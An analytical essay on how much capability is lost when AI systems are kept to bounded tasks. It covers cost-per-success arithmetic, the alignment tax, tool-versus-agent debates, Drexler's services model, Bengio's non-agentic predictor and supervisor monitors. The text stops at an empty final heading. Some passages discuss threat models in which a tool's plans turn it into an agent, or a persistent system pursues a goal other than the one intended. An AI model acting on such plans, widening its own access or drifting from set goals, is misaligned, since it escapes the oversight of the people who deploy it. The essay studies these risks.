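# How much capability is lost when AI systems are kept to bounded tasks

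## What bounded tasks are, and how a loss of capability is measured

A bounded task is one whose goal, scope, resources and end point a person has set before the AI system starts work. "Translate these forty product descriptions into Spanish with this glossary, then stop" is an example. The opposite is open-ended goal pursuit, in which a system works towards a broad aim such as "raise our sales in Spain", chooses its own subtasks and has no fixed end point. Most real uses lie between the two, and the same software can often be used for either.

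People keep AI systems to bounded tasks because the results are easier to check, mistakes do less damage, and it is clearer who answers for them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, notes that some researchers have argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous systems. But a system kept to bounded tasks may do less than it could with more freedom. The capability penalty is the performance lost when someone imposes a limit while the underlying AI model stays the same. The penalty is negative if the limit improves performance, which happens more often than one might expect.

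### The parts of an AI system

Here, "model" means a language model, a trained network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An assistant, the simplest thing to build from a model, answers one request at a time and leaves the actions to the user. The closest concept in the older theoretical debate is "tool AI", an AI that informs or computes but does not act on its own. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It runs a web search or a command, reads the result, and uses it to decide the next step.

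The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its tools, its memory and a loop to run in. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page on how the nonprofit tests AI systems, explains that before a test starts, staff try the model on a small practice set of tasks, pick a suitable harness, and adjust it to remove spurious failures. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

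A fixed workflow is a sequence of model calls and program steps that a developer sets and the model cannot reorder. To handle an invoice, for example, a program might extract the text, a model call find the amount due, a second program compare it with the order, and a second model call draft the reply. In *Building effective agents*, Willison credits Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic with clearly distinguishing workflows, which follow pre-defined patterns, from agents, in which the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* compares the workflow to a script and the agent to a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next move based on the situation, and adds that many real systems mix the two. A developer can, for instance, put an agent inside one step of a fixed workflow.

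To compare such systems, researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A related measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can run unattended. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

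The same multiple of human time can correspond to different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A limit that cut a model's horizon from 30 minutes to 3 would therefore remove much less ability than one that cut it from 5 hours to 30 minutes, though both are tenfold cuts.

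### Five limits that people often confuse

The word "bounded" can refer to any of five limits on an AI system, and a system can be tightly restricted in one of these ways and only loosely in the others.

One way a task can be bounded is by who sets the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a current example. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so the goal comes from a person even when the work is long.

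Who chooses the steps of a task is separate from how narrow the task is. In a fixed workflow, the model chooses none of the steps. When the user edits a plan before the work begins, the user and the model share the choice. An agent given only an instruction chooses all the steps, however narrow the instruction is.

A task can also be bounded by limiting access, meaning which files, accounts, websites and programs the system can read, change or use. The usual rule in computer security is least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its current task needs. Access limits make some steps unavailable but don't set the order of the rest.

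An approval is a person's consent to an action before the system carries it out. Developers can require approval for every action, only for risky ones (such as a payment or a deletion), or never. Finally, they can limit how much time, money or how many tokens the system may use. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. Some limit of this kind is almost always present. METR's test runs stop at a token and time limit, so even the "free" side of a typical experiment is bounded in this way.

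*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to act without the user's involvement, and it sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning with the agent and can take over at any moment. At level 3, the user is a consultant, who gives preferences and feedback when the agent asks but cannot take over. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off. At level 5, the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

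The essay follows one request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, through all five levels with the same model and tools. At level 1, the user searches, reads and picks the datasets, while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report with figures. This example supports the essay's main claim that autonomy is a design decision and not a by-product of capability. A very capable agent can be made to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-scoped job.

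The essay also separates autonomy from what it calls agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. An agent that works through sums all day unsupervised with only a calculator has much autonomy but little agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has much agency but little autonomy. Of the five limits, the autonomy levels mostly concern steps and approvals, while agency concerns access. The goal hardly varies, since even at level 5 the request still comes from the user, so a "fully autonomous" agent in this sense may still be doing a bounded task.

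The claim about design seems right up to a point, and measuring a capability penalty depends on it, because the measurement requires changing the limits while keeping the model the same. But the model's capability restricts the developer's choice, since a weak model placed at level 5 will fail at a hard task. The essay's proposed test of autonomy, an "assisted evaluation", doesn't fully separate capability from design either. The agent first works alone, and a standby user then gives it more and more help until it passes a set threshold. The least help it needed determines its level. A better model therefore gets a higher level with no change in the design, so the test measures capability along with the design decision it was meant to isolate.

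### Four ways to state the loss

The basic definition is a subtraction. Take one model, one set of tasks and one budget. Let the system work freely, then impose the limit, and compare:

penalty = success rate of the free system − success rate of the bounded system

The drop in success rate is measured in percentage points. Dividing it by the free system's success rate gives the relative penalty, which is the share of the original ability that the limit removes. Both measures are useful because a ten-point drop from 80% removes one eighth of the system's original ability, while the same drop from 20% removes half.

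Success rates leave out money. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, supply the standard correction. If one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, and attempts are independent, one needs 1/R attempts on average for a success, so the expected cost of a correct result is C/R. Where the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite, and for that reason Erol and colleagues add a human expert to the list of available options, at the price of the expert's time. For bounded systems the human cost has to go into C as well, since people write the specification and approve the steps:

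cost per success = (machine cost per task + human cost per task) ÷ success rate

The assumption of independence is doubtful. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task from the third it always failed produces only more failures. It is safer to use the formula to describe what a batch of work cost per useful result than to estimate the cost of finishing the remaining tasks.

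Success rates also leave out work that never reaches the bounded system. Someone has to specify a bounded task before it can begin, but nobody can specify some of the work people want done. Counting successes as a share of all the tasks people wanted done, whether or not they were attempted, corrects for this.

An invented example compares these measures. A firm has 100 tasks. A free agent attempts them all at $2 each and solves 80. A bounded system with the same model costs $0.50 a task to run and solves 70, but each task also takes $3 of somebody's time to specify and approve. The firm then adds 20 tasks that nobody could specify beforehand. The free agent solves 8 of these, and the bounded system cannot start any.

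| | Free agent | Bounded system | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the 100 specified tasks | 80% | 70% | 10 points (12.5% relative) |
| Cost per success, machine only | $2.50 | $0.71 | |
| Cost per success, with human time | $2.50 | $5.00 | |
| Success on all 120 wanted tasks | 73.3% | 58.3% | 15 points (20.5% relative) |

The bounded system costs less than a third as much as the other system if human time is left out, and twice as much if it is counted. Changing only the list of tasks increases the penalty from 10 to 15 points.

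The table includes no human time for the free agent, but a firm that relied on it would surely have someone check the results. If that check costs $2 a task, the free agent's cost per success rises to $5.00 and its advantage disappears. At $3 a task, it rises to $6.25. The bounded system's $3 of human time recurs with every task, whereas a one-time expense is spread over all of them. If the firm instead spent $300 once to build a fixed workflow that needed no approvals, that would come to $3 a task over 100 tasks but three cents a task over 10,000, and at the higher volume the bounded system's cost per success would fall to about $0.76. The volume of similar work can therefore decide which arrangement is cheaper, even if neither success rate changes.

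At $2 an attempt, the extra 20 tasks cost the free agent $40 and yield 8 successes. That is $5.00 per success, twice its average on the other hundred tasks. The work that bounded systems miss may well be work that free agents also do poorly. Bounded systems still lose some capability, but less than the number of missed tasks implies.

### Why a limit can help

There is a simple argument that the penalty can never be negative. However good a developer's fixed workflow is, a free agent with the same model and tools could carry out the same steps in the same order, or do something else. If it planned perfectly, it would therefore do at least as well as the workflow.

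*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides notation that makes the argument exact. An agent has a set of permitted actions and a policy, a rule that turns the history so far into a probability for each next action. Each policy has an expected return, the average reward it earns. A fixed workflow is one policy among many, or a small family of them. The best expected return in a set of policies cannot be lower than the best in any subset. The frontier in *Cost-of-Pass*, the lowest available cost of a correct answer, has the same property. It never rises when a new model is added, because buyers can ignore that model.

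In the same notation, the argument applies when the bounded options are a subset of the free ones. This is true of limits on access, which shrink the set of actions, limits on steps, which shrink the set of policies, and limits on running time, which shorten the history. A required approval is different because the person giving it may have information that the model lacks. A user who rejects a bad plan adds information as well as a restriction, and a free agent could not have reproduced that information. If the system picks its own goals, the bounded and free systems no longer pursue the same reward, so comparing their success rates requires an outside standard. The argument also assumes that an agent uses no more resources than a workflow to follow the same steps, which is not quite true when the agent must spend tokens on decisions that a program makes without them.

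Actual agents are not perfect planners. One can split the measured penalty into three parts:

measured penalty = value of the extra options − shortfall of the free system + shortfall of the bounded system

The value of the extra options is the gap between the best possible free plan and the best possible bounded one, and it is never below zero. Each system's shortfall is the gap between what it could have achieved under its rules and what it did achieve. If the best free plan in the invented example would solve 95 of the 100 tasks and the best workflow 75, the extra options are worth 20 tasks. The free agent solved 80, a shortfall of 15, and the bounded system solved 70, a shortfall of 5, so the penalty is 20 − 15 + 5 = 10. If the free agent made more planning errors and solved only 65, its shortfall would be 30 and the penalty would be 20 − 30 + 5 = −5. The limit would then appear to help,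 even though the free agent had every option that the workflow had and more.

A negative penalty means that the free agent planned worse than whoever designed the bounded workflow. This is partly due to the designer's experience. A developer who has seen a hundred invoices go wrong knows to build in a check of the amount against the order, while the free agent has to think of that check each time. The penalty can therefore vary for the same task, and it moves closer to zero when the free agent plans better or is given the designer's notes.

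Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *CB-Orchestrator*, illustrate how much of the difficulty lies in inventing a procedure. They observe that using one workflow for every question is needlessly heavy for easy questions and too weak for hard ones, but that writing a new workflow for each question is a hard programming problem. "Choosing is much easier than creating", they write. Their system first builds a pool of workflows and then learns which one suits which question. Using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, it averaged 81.4% on four benchmarks of mathematics and coding. The same model averaged 73.2% when asked directly, and so did AutoAgents, an earlier system that generates its own team of agents. In this comparison, inventing a structure added nothing to the plain model's score, while choosing among good ready-made structures added about eight points. The model is old and weak by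 the standards of late 2026, so the size of the gap is little guide to how current agents would perform.

### What distorts the comparison

The definition requires the same model, tasks and budget. Experiments rarely keep all three the same, and the differences can make the measured loss too large or too small.

Tuning is the hardest thing to equalise. A team that spends several weeks building a workflow and then tests it against an agent in its default harness will find a small or negative penalty. A company that sells agents has an incentive to tune the agent more carefully, which would make the penalty look larger. Tuning can also be automated. Sun and colleagues' system used training questions with known answers to help build its pool, while plain prompting had no such preparation. METR adjusts the harness on one set of tasks and scores on another, which prevents tuning to the test itself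 but cannot ensure that both sides of a comparison are tuned with equal care.

Comparing the two systems on equal budgets requires choosing which spending to equalise. In the invented example, the free agent used $2 of computing per task and the bounded system $0.50. On equal computing spending, the bounded system should have had four attempts at each task, and if the firm could recognise a good result, its success rate would probably pass 70%. On equal total spending, the free agent should have had more, because the bounded system took $3.50 per task in total. However, Erol and colleagues found that two common ways of spending more on an answer, taking a majority vote over several attempts and having the model revise its own work, produced small gains that rarely justified the cost. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025.

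Papers seldom include the cost of human time, whether it is the developer's time for a workflow or the time someone spends reviewing what an agent did. The checking figures above show that a couple of dollars per task can reverse the ranking.

Finally, the choice of tasks can bias the measurement. A benchmark that a computer can score needs tasks with a clear goal and a clear end, so its tasks are bounded. METR describes its own as "self-contained and well-specified", and much cleaner than most paid work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks and away from the messiness of real work. Whoever wrote the benchmark has already specified the tasks for both the bounded system and the free agent. If the free agent's real advantage is in finding out what needs doing, the benchmark doesn't measure it, and the measured capability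 penalty is too low.

The hidden part may not be large, though. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when the scoring was holistic instead of automatic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite has longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help. Results like these show that free agents also do worse on less tidy tasks. They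 do not show how a bounded system would have done on the same work, and the penalty depends on the difference between the two.

### The alignment tax

Writers on AI safety use an older and broader term, "alignment tax", for what is given up to make a system safe. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems act as people intend, defines it as the extra developer time, extra computing power or lost performance involved in ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. The tax can range from nothing, which leaves no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to all of the system's performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. For cases between these extremes, the entry attributes two approaches to the researcher Paul Christiano, which are to make companies and governments willing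 to accept the tax or to do technical work that lowers it.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax further in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning it. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3. The performance tax can also be negative. People rating answers preferred those of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger.

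Leike also proposed measuring the tax by how much more computing it takes to recover the lost performance, rather than by how far performance falls with a fixed amount of computing. If the safer model always needs two attempts to match one by the other model, the tax is 100%. (Leike puts the tax at 40% when a tenth of all tasks need the best of four attempts. By the same calculation it should be 30%, unless the four attempts follow a first one that failed.) This measure can also be used for bounded tasks, but while more computing can make up for a model's random errors within its steps, it can't make up for a file the system may not open or a task that nobody was able to specify.

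The capability penalty partly overlaps with the alignment tax. A company that spends months training a model to behave well, and then doesn't restrict it to bounded tasks, incurs an alignment tax but no capability penalty. Another company may put a model into a fixed workflow because this is cheaper and more predictable, and so incur the penalty without having thought about safety. When people choose bounded tasks as the safety measure, the penalty is the performance part of the tax, and the hours spent on specifications, workflows and approvals count towards its development and delay parts.

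## Theoretical arguments about whether bounded systems must be weaker

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that very capable AI could work as Google Maps does. The program scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. On this account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. A tool then shows the user the result, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, people could use the intelligence of an advanced AI without letting it act, and would lose only the convenience of having it carry out the action for them.

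In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that the loss from this proposal would be much larger. In his view, tools would get less done and be less intelligent, because the ability to choose actions also improves thinking and learning.

### What an agent gains by acting

The most familiar advantage of an agent is speed, since it doesn't wait for people. Gwern applies Amdahl's law from computer engineering, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a human supervisor accounts for half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the overall speed.

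The same arithmetic gives the benefit of removing the person:

speed-up = (machine time + human time) ÷ machine time

If a machine works on a job for 60 minutes and a person then spends 5 minutes approving the result, dropping the approval makes the job about 8% faster. If a better model does the machine's share in 5 minutes, dropping the approval doubles the speed, and if the model needs only 1 minute, the job becomes six times as fast. Because the approval time stays the same, the share of elapsed time that systems spend waiting for people should rise with each faster generation of models, unless people move to fewer and later checks. Anyone with timestamped logs can measure this share.

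People can also make the result worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among moves the program suggested. By about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including misclicks, and the human role shrank to preparing openings. If other work follows this pattern, a person's contribution to a human–AI team should shrink with each model generation and eventually turn negative. Chess is a favourable case for the argument, though, because the program has the full position. A manager approving a payment may know something about the supplier that isn't available to the model.

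An agent can also choose what to learn from. Suppose a learner has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. If the test temperatures are chosen at random, it needs on the order of a thousand results to locate the threshold to within a degree. If it picks each test itself, it can start at 500, go on to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and finish after about ten. On simple problems of this kind, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Real problems are messier, but it is easy to test the prediction that, with equal numbers of experiments or searches, a system that selects its own should learn more than one that works from a list.

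A system gains in a similar way from choosing its own computations. Neural networks with attention mechanisms give more weight to the parts of an input that matter most, and other designs compute for longer on harder inputs or look things up in an external memory. Gwern counts all of these as small actions. With the same total computing budget, a system that chooses how much computation to use on each question should therefore beat one that uses a fixed amount, especially when easy and hard questions are mixed together.

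The last advantage is learning from results. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which took it to about the level of a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that no human game contained. A fixed set of random robot-arm movements will contain almost no successful grips to learn from, whereas an agent controlling the arm can try its best guess, see what happens and try a better one. If Gwern is right, systems that learn from their own results should outperform systems trained on fixed records, especially where the records contain few successes.

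Gwern concedes that such agents are harder to build, can need much more computing to train, and sometimes learn less from each example. He calls reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But he argues that agents will eventually outperform bounded systems as computing gets cheaper and tasks get harder.

The examples support a narrower conclusion, that developers can use agent-like methods to train a system and then keep the finished system to bounded tasks. AlphaGo learned by acting, but every game it played was a bounded task, with fixed rules, a fixed goal and a definite end. Attention is now part of nearly every language model, including those that only translate. A bounded system has to give up only the advantages it would need while working, such as acting without approval, running its own experiments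 and learning on the job.

Gwern also argues that a free system can always imitate a restricted one, but adds two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and it must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. An agent new to a company may meet neither condition, so a tool could do better there for a while.

### Whether a tool would stay a tool

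Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's own advice could undo the restriction. Suppose a user asks for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which is intelligent and may be able to improve itself, so for almost any goal the best plan includes turning the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit. The plan might have the user copy the software into an agent's design, or consult the tool so often and follow it so faithfully that the tool in effect acts through the user.

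A commenter objected that a tool instructed to do something finite and then stop would not create agents that carry on. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan can still turn the tool into an agent. Another commenter wanted a definition of when a tool becomes an agent before anyone speculated about how tools might fail. Armstrong granted that the case was a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalized.

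The argument assumes that agents are more capable than tools, so it can't show that they are. If an agent would do the job no better than a person following the tool's advice, the plan to create one would not rank first. The argument does give a reason to think that the limit may be unstable even if nobody sets out to remove it. Researchers could test this with planning problems that come with a fixed list of resources, including the model itself. They would measure the share of plans that give the model more access, a longer run or fewer approvals. On Armstrong's reasoning, that share should rise as models get better at planning.

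Another argument, made by some AI safety researchers, is that skill at long tasks and goal-directed behaviour are nearly the same property, and they would be surprised to see much of one without the other. Over weeks of work, suppliers run out of parts, colleagues leave, and tests fail for unforeseen reasons. A system that finishes anyway has to notice each obstacle, find a way round it and return to the same target. To an observer this looks like wanting the target, whatever is happening inside the system. These researchers also warn that the target the system keeps returning to may differ from the one its developers trained it on or its user asked for.

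This argument seems largely right, but it applies to some limits and not others. A builder can be stubborn about finishing a house to somebody else's design, budget and deadline, and an AI system could likewise be persistent about a goal that a person has set and bounded. But no system can follow a fixed list of steps after an obstacle has made one of them impossible. If the argument holds, the capability lost by fixing the steps should grow with the length of the task, while the capability lost by fixing the goal need not. Researchers could test this by plotting the loss against task length for a single model. They could also give models with different time horizons the same obstacles, and the models with longer horizons should recover more often.

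### General ability from bounded services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people don't have to choose between a weak tool and a powerful agent. He proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Some translate texts or design parts, and others test, criticise or coordinate that work. Developing new services is itself one of the services, so the collection can expand until it covers whatever people want done. It can include agents, as products built for particular tasks.

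The expansion depends on automating AI research, which Drexler argues will happen. If advances in AI allow people to automate human tasks bit by bit, they will also automate the parts of AI research that people still do, since those are human tasks too. This speeds up further advances without any single system having to rewrite itself. In 2019 the available examples were automatic searches for better network designs and training settings. Drexler expected people to go on deciding what to search for, at least for some time. OpenAI's automated research intern is a more advanced case of the same division of labour.

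Gwern's arguments about learning and speed also have replies in Drexler's services model. A system's results can be used for learning that happens elsewhere. Self-driving cars, for example, can send the experience of millions of miles a day to a development centre, which trains the next version for the whole fleet. The fleet therefore learns even though each car provides a stable service between upgrades. On speed, Drexler agrees that competition will push people to hand over fast decisions, as in financial trading and missile defence. In strategy, however, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. Requiring human approval should therefore reduce performance a great deal where decisions take seconds and very little where they take weeks. Comparing the same approval rule across different kinds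 of work would test this.

Drexler thinks a single general agent would add nothing to such a collection. It would need the equivalent of every service and some way of coordinating them, so putting everything into one system would hide the complexity without removing it. The report's main example is biomedical research, which consists of very different jobs, from modelling cells to allocating funds and treating patients. The law already requires human oversight of several of these jobs. Oversight is part of the work in those cases, so a system can't do the work faster by skipping it.

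Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, disputes this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and Ngo gives writing the comments as an example. It required a general impression of Drexler's ideas, formed over many conversations and revised during the writing, and it is hard to see how an understanding service would pass that impression to an essay-writing service.

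Ngo accepts modules as such but objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it passes work to the next. Systems that learn their own internal divisions had already beaten hand-designed ones on fairly simple tasks. Many services would also need the same basic abilities, so merging the services would be more efficient.

A coordinator able to combine the services for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow complex plans for as long as they took. That is close to the kind of agent the model was supposed to make unnecessary. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator from bounded services too, in which case they disagree about how well such a coordinator would compete. Ngo also expected firms to remove people who no longer improved on the machine's advice, even the chief executive, and to end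 up with one system instructed to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

Language models have since settled part of the dispute. One general model now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions, as Ngo's point about shared faculties would suggest, whereas Drexler had pictured developers assembling broad competence from differentiated components. This weakens the argument that a general agent would be needlessly complicated to build, since the model is already broad. But language models have also made services easier to build. A developer can give a general model a narrow role with a prompt, a few tools and perhaps some extra training, and can have a second copy criticise the first. This limits the model's role without limiting its knowledge. Drexler had anticipated this for translation, where a system benefits from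 knowing history, chemistry and psychology even though its task is only to turn one text into another.

A bounded system therefore needn't know less than a free one. Ngo's question about coordination remains open, but researchers can now test it directly by running the same model on the same tasks, with equal budgets, as a single agent and as a team with set roles. They can then count the errors that arise when one role hands its work to the next. The services model implies a small difference between the single agent and the team, while Ngo's objections imply a large one on work that depends on a single overall understanding, such as a long argument or the design of a program.

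### Removing one part of agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so taking away any one would remove most of the danger. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has no goals and very little ability to act. One component generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system keeps no memory between questions.

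The Scientist AI proposal bears directly on Gwern's point about choosing data, because the system would hold several competing theories and suggest the experiments most likely to show which is right. People would run or simulate the experiments and feed back the results, and the cycle would repeat. Such a system should need about as many experiments as an equally intelligent agent to reach the same conclusion, but it would have to wait for people to carry them out. The wait may hardly matter in a field where each trial takes months, but it would matter a great deal in software, where an agent can run thousands of tests in an afternoon.

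Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and having a program carry out the answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build on this possibility to answer the objection that non-agentic systems would lose out because competitive AI must run experiments, use tools and adapt as it goes. They argue that the whole system may act, provided that the component making the predictions stays honest and has no goals. Ordinary program code that people can inspect, or people themselves, would carry out the actions.

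One restriction survives this reply. Developers may not train the predictor on the consequences of its own outputs, since that would reward it for steering the world. Scientist AI thus gives up, on purpose, the advantage that took AlphaGo past human players. Nobody yet knows how much this costs. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

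probability ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, and C is the most that training could increase that share. They argue that both are small, but neither measures how useful the predictor would be. Their argument that the predictor would be accurate assumes ample data and computing, and they describe what a key part of the system must do without giving a finished algorithm for it. A fair test would start two systems from the same data and computing budget, reward only one for the outcomes of its actions, and compare both on forecasting and on long tasks. If the reasoning above is right, the gap between them should be much smaller in forecasting than on long tasks.

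*AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) gives the predictor a more modest role, as a supervisor within a larger set of safeguards. It would forecast the likely consequences of an agent's proposed actions, such as deploying a software patch. The agent keeps its freedom to plan, so the penalty comes from the checking. Each check could take as much computing as running a first-rate model, because Bengio and colleagues require the supervisor to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Work would also be lost whenever the supervisor blocked a harmless action. Both the computing and the lost work can be measured, the second as the share of harmless actions blocked for a given share of harmful ones caught.

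Developers can also restrict a system's intelligence by training it in a single specialised field. Bengio and colleagues think that narrow agents, such as ones that drive cars or operate drug-discovery robots, might be safe enough to use. Some safety researchers hope, more ambitiously, for a system whose abilities are high enough to deliver most of the benefits of superintelligent AI but too uneven to allow a catastrophe. It would excel in its own field and be mediocre in others. People would limit its effects, more strictly outside that field than within it, and keep the power to interrupt it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an encouraging precedent.

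Critics doubt that the world would stop there, because other developers would soon be able to build something stronger, and a society sensible enough to hold back would hardly be rushing ahead now. The proposal's supporters also recognise that in fields such as medical research, the abilities that do the most good are hard to separate from those that could do great harm. It is also unclear whether abilities will stay uneven. In early 2025 supporters could point to OpenAI's o1, which answered doctoral-level science questions but couldn't reliably play noughts and crosses. That unevenness may have been a passing defect of one generation of models rather than something developers can design for. The proposal can work only if abilities vary fairly independently across models and developers can weaken a dangerous ability without losing much of the useful one. If test scores in different fields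 keep rising together, the band will be narrow or empty.

### What checks are worth when errors accumulate

A short calculation shows how a bounded arrangement can beat a free one by a wide margin. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now divide the task into ten segments of ten steps. Someone checks each segment at its end, and if it has failed, the agent does it again, once. A single attempt at a segment succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904. Both attempts fail with probability 0.096² ≈ 0.009, so a segment ends well about 99.1% of the time, and all ten do so with probability

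0.991¹⁰ ≈ 0.91

The success rate rises from 37% to 91%, so the capability penalty is about minus 55 points. This requires ten checks and about ten extra steps of repeated work. Second attempts aren't checked, because there is no third attempt if they fail. Where the checks are placed matters as much as having them. With a single check at the end and one retry of the whole task, the success rate is only 60%, and the agent takes 163 steps on average.

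The benefit depends heavily on how reliable each step is:

| Success per step | 100 steps, no checks | Ten checked segments, one retry each | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 17.3% | 16.7 points |
| 99% | 36.6% | 91.2% | 54.6 points |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 99.9% | 9.4 points |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | over 99.99% | 1.0 point |

Checks help mid-range agents most, because a poor agent often fails the same segment twice and an excellent one rarely needs the second attempt. Dividing the gain in the chance of finishing by the ten checks gives the most that each check can be worth, as a share of the finished job's value. This limit is about 5.5% at 99% reliability per step but 0.1% at 99.99%, and few human reviewers cost that little.

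The calculation assumes that the checks are perfect. If they catch 80% of failed segments, the success rate falls from 91% to 76%, and if they catch half, it falls to 58%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. METR's repeated runs with GPT-5 cast doubt on independence. If half of the failed segments would fail again on every attempt, the success rate falls to about 60%. Researchers can find the right figure for a given model by rerunning failed segments and counting how many succeed.

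Outside checks add less when an agent corrects itself. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and outside checks add 9 points instead of 55. However, the errors it misses are probably the ones it is bad at recognising, so a checker with different blind spots would be more useful than a second look by the same model. Drexler similarly argues that reviews and adversarial tests depend on evaluators who are independent of the designer, and he sees diversity among AI systems as the way to supply them.

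The gain comes from the information in the check and doesn't require a person to dictate the steps. A free agent that stopped after every ten steps and asked for a check would also reach 91%. But a checker has to know what a correct intermediate result looks like, which is much easier when somebody has defined beforehand where each segment ends and what it should produce. Work that doesn't divide this way, such as the essay in Ngo's example, may have nothing to check until the end.

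Checks become less valuable as agents get more reliable only if tasks stay the same length. An agent that gets 99.99% of its steps right hardly needs checking over 100 steps, but it completes a 10,000-step task only 37% of the time. Splitting that task into ten checked segments of 1,000 steps raises the success rate to 91%. Each check then covers a hundred times as much work as it would if the 100-step task were split into ten, and may take the checker proportionally longer.

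## Experiments comparing fixed procedures with agents that plan their own steps

Two experiments from 2026 each gave one model the same problems twice, once inside a fixed procedure and once as an agent that planned its own steps. The fixed procedures scored eight points higher on average in the first experiment, but the agents scored 15 to 43 points higher in the second. Both experiments varied whether the model chose its own steps, but the second also changed what the system could look at.

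### Hand-built workflows on 19 benchmarks

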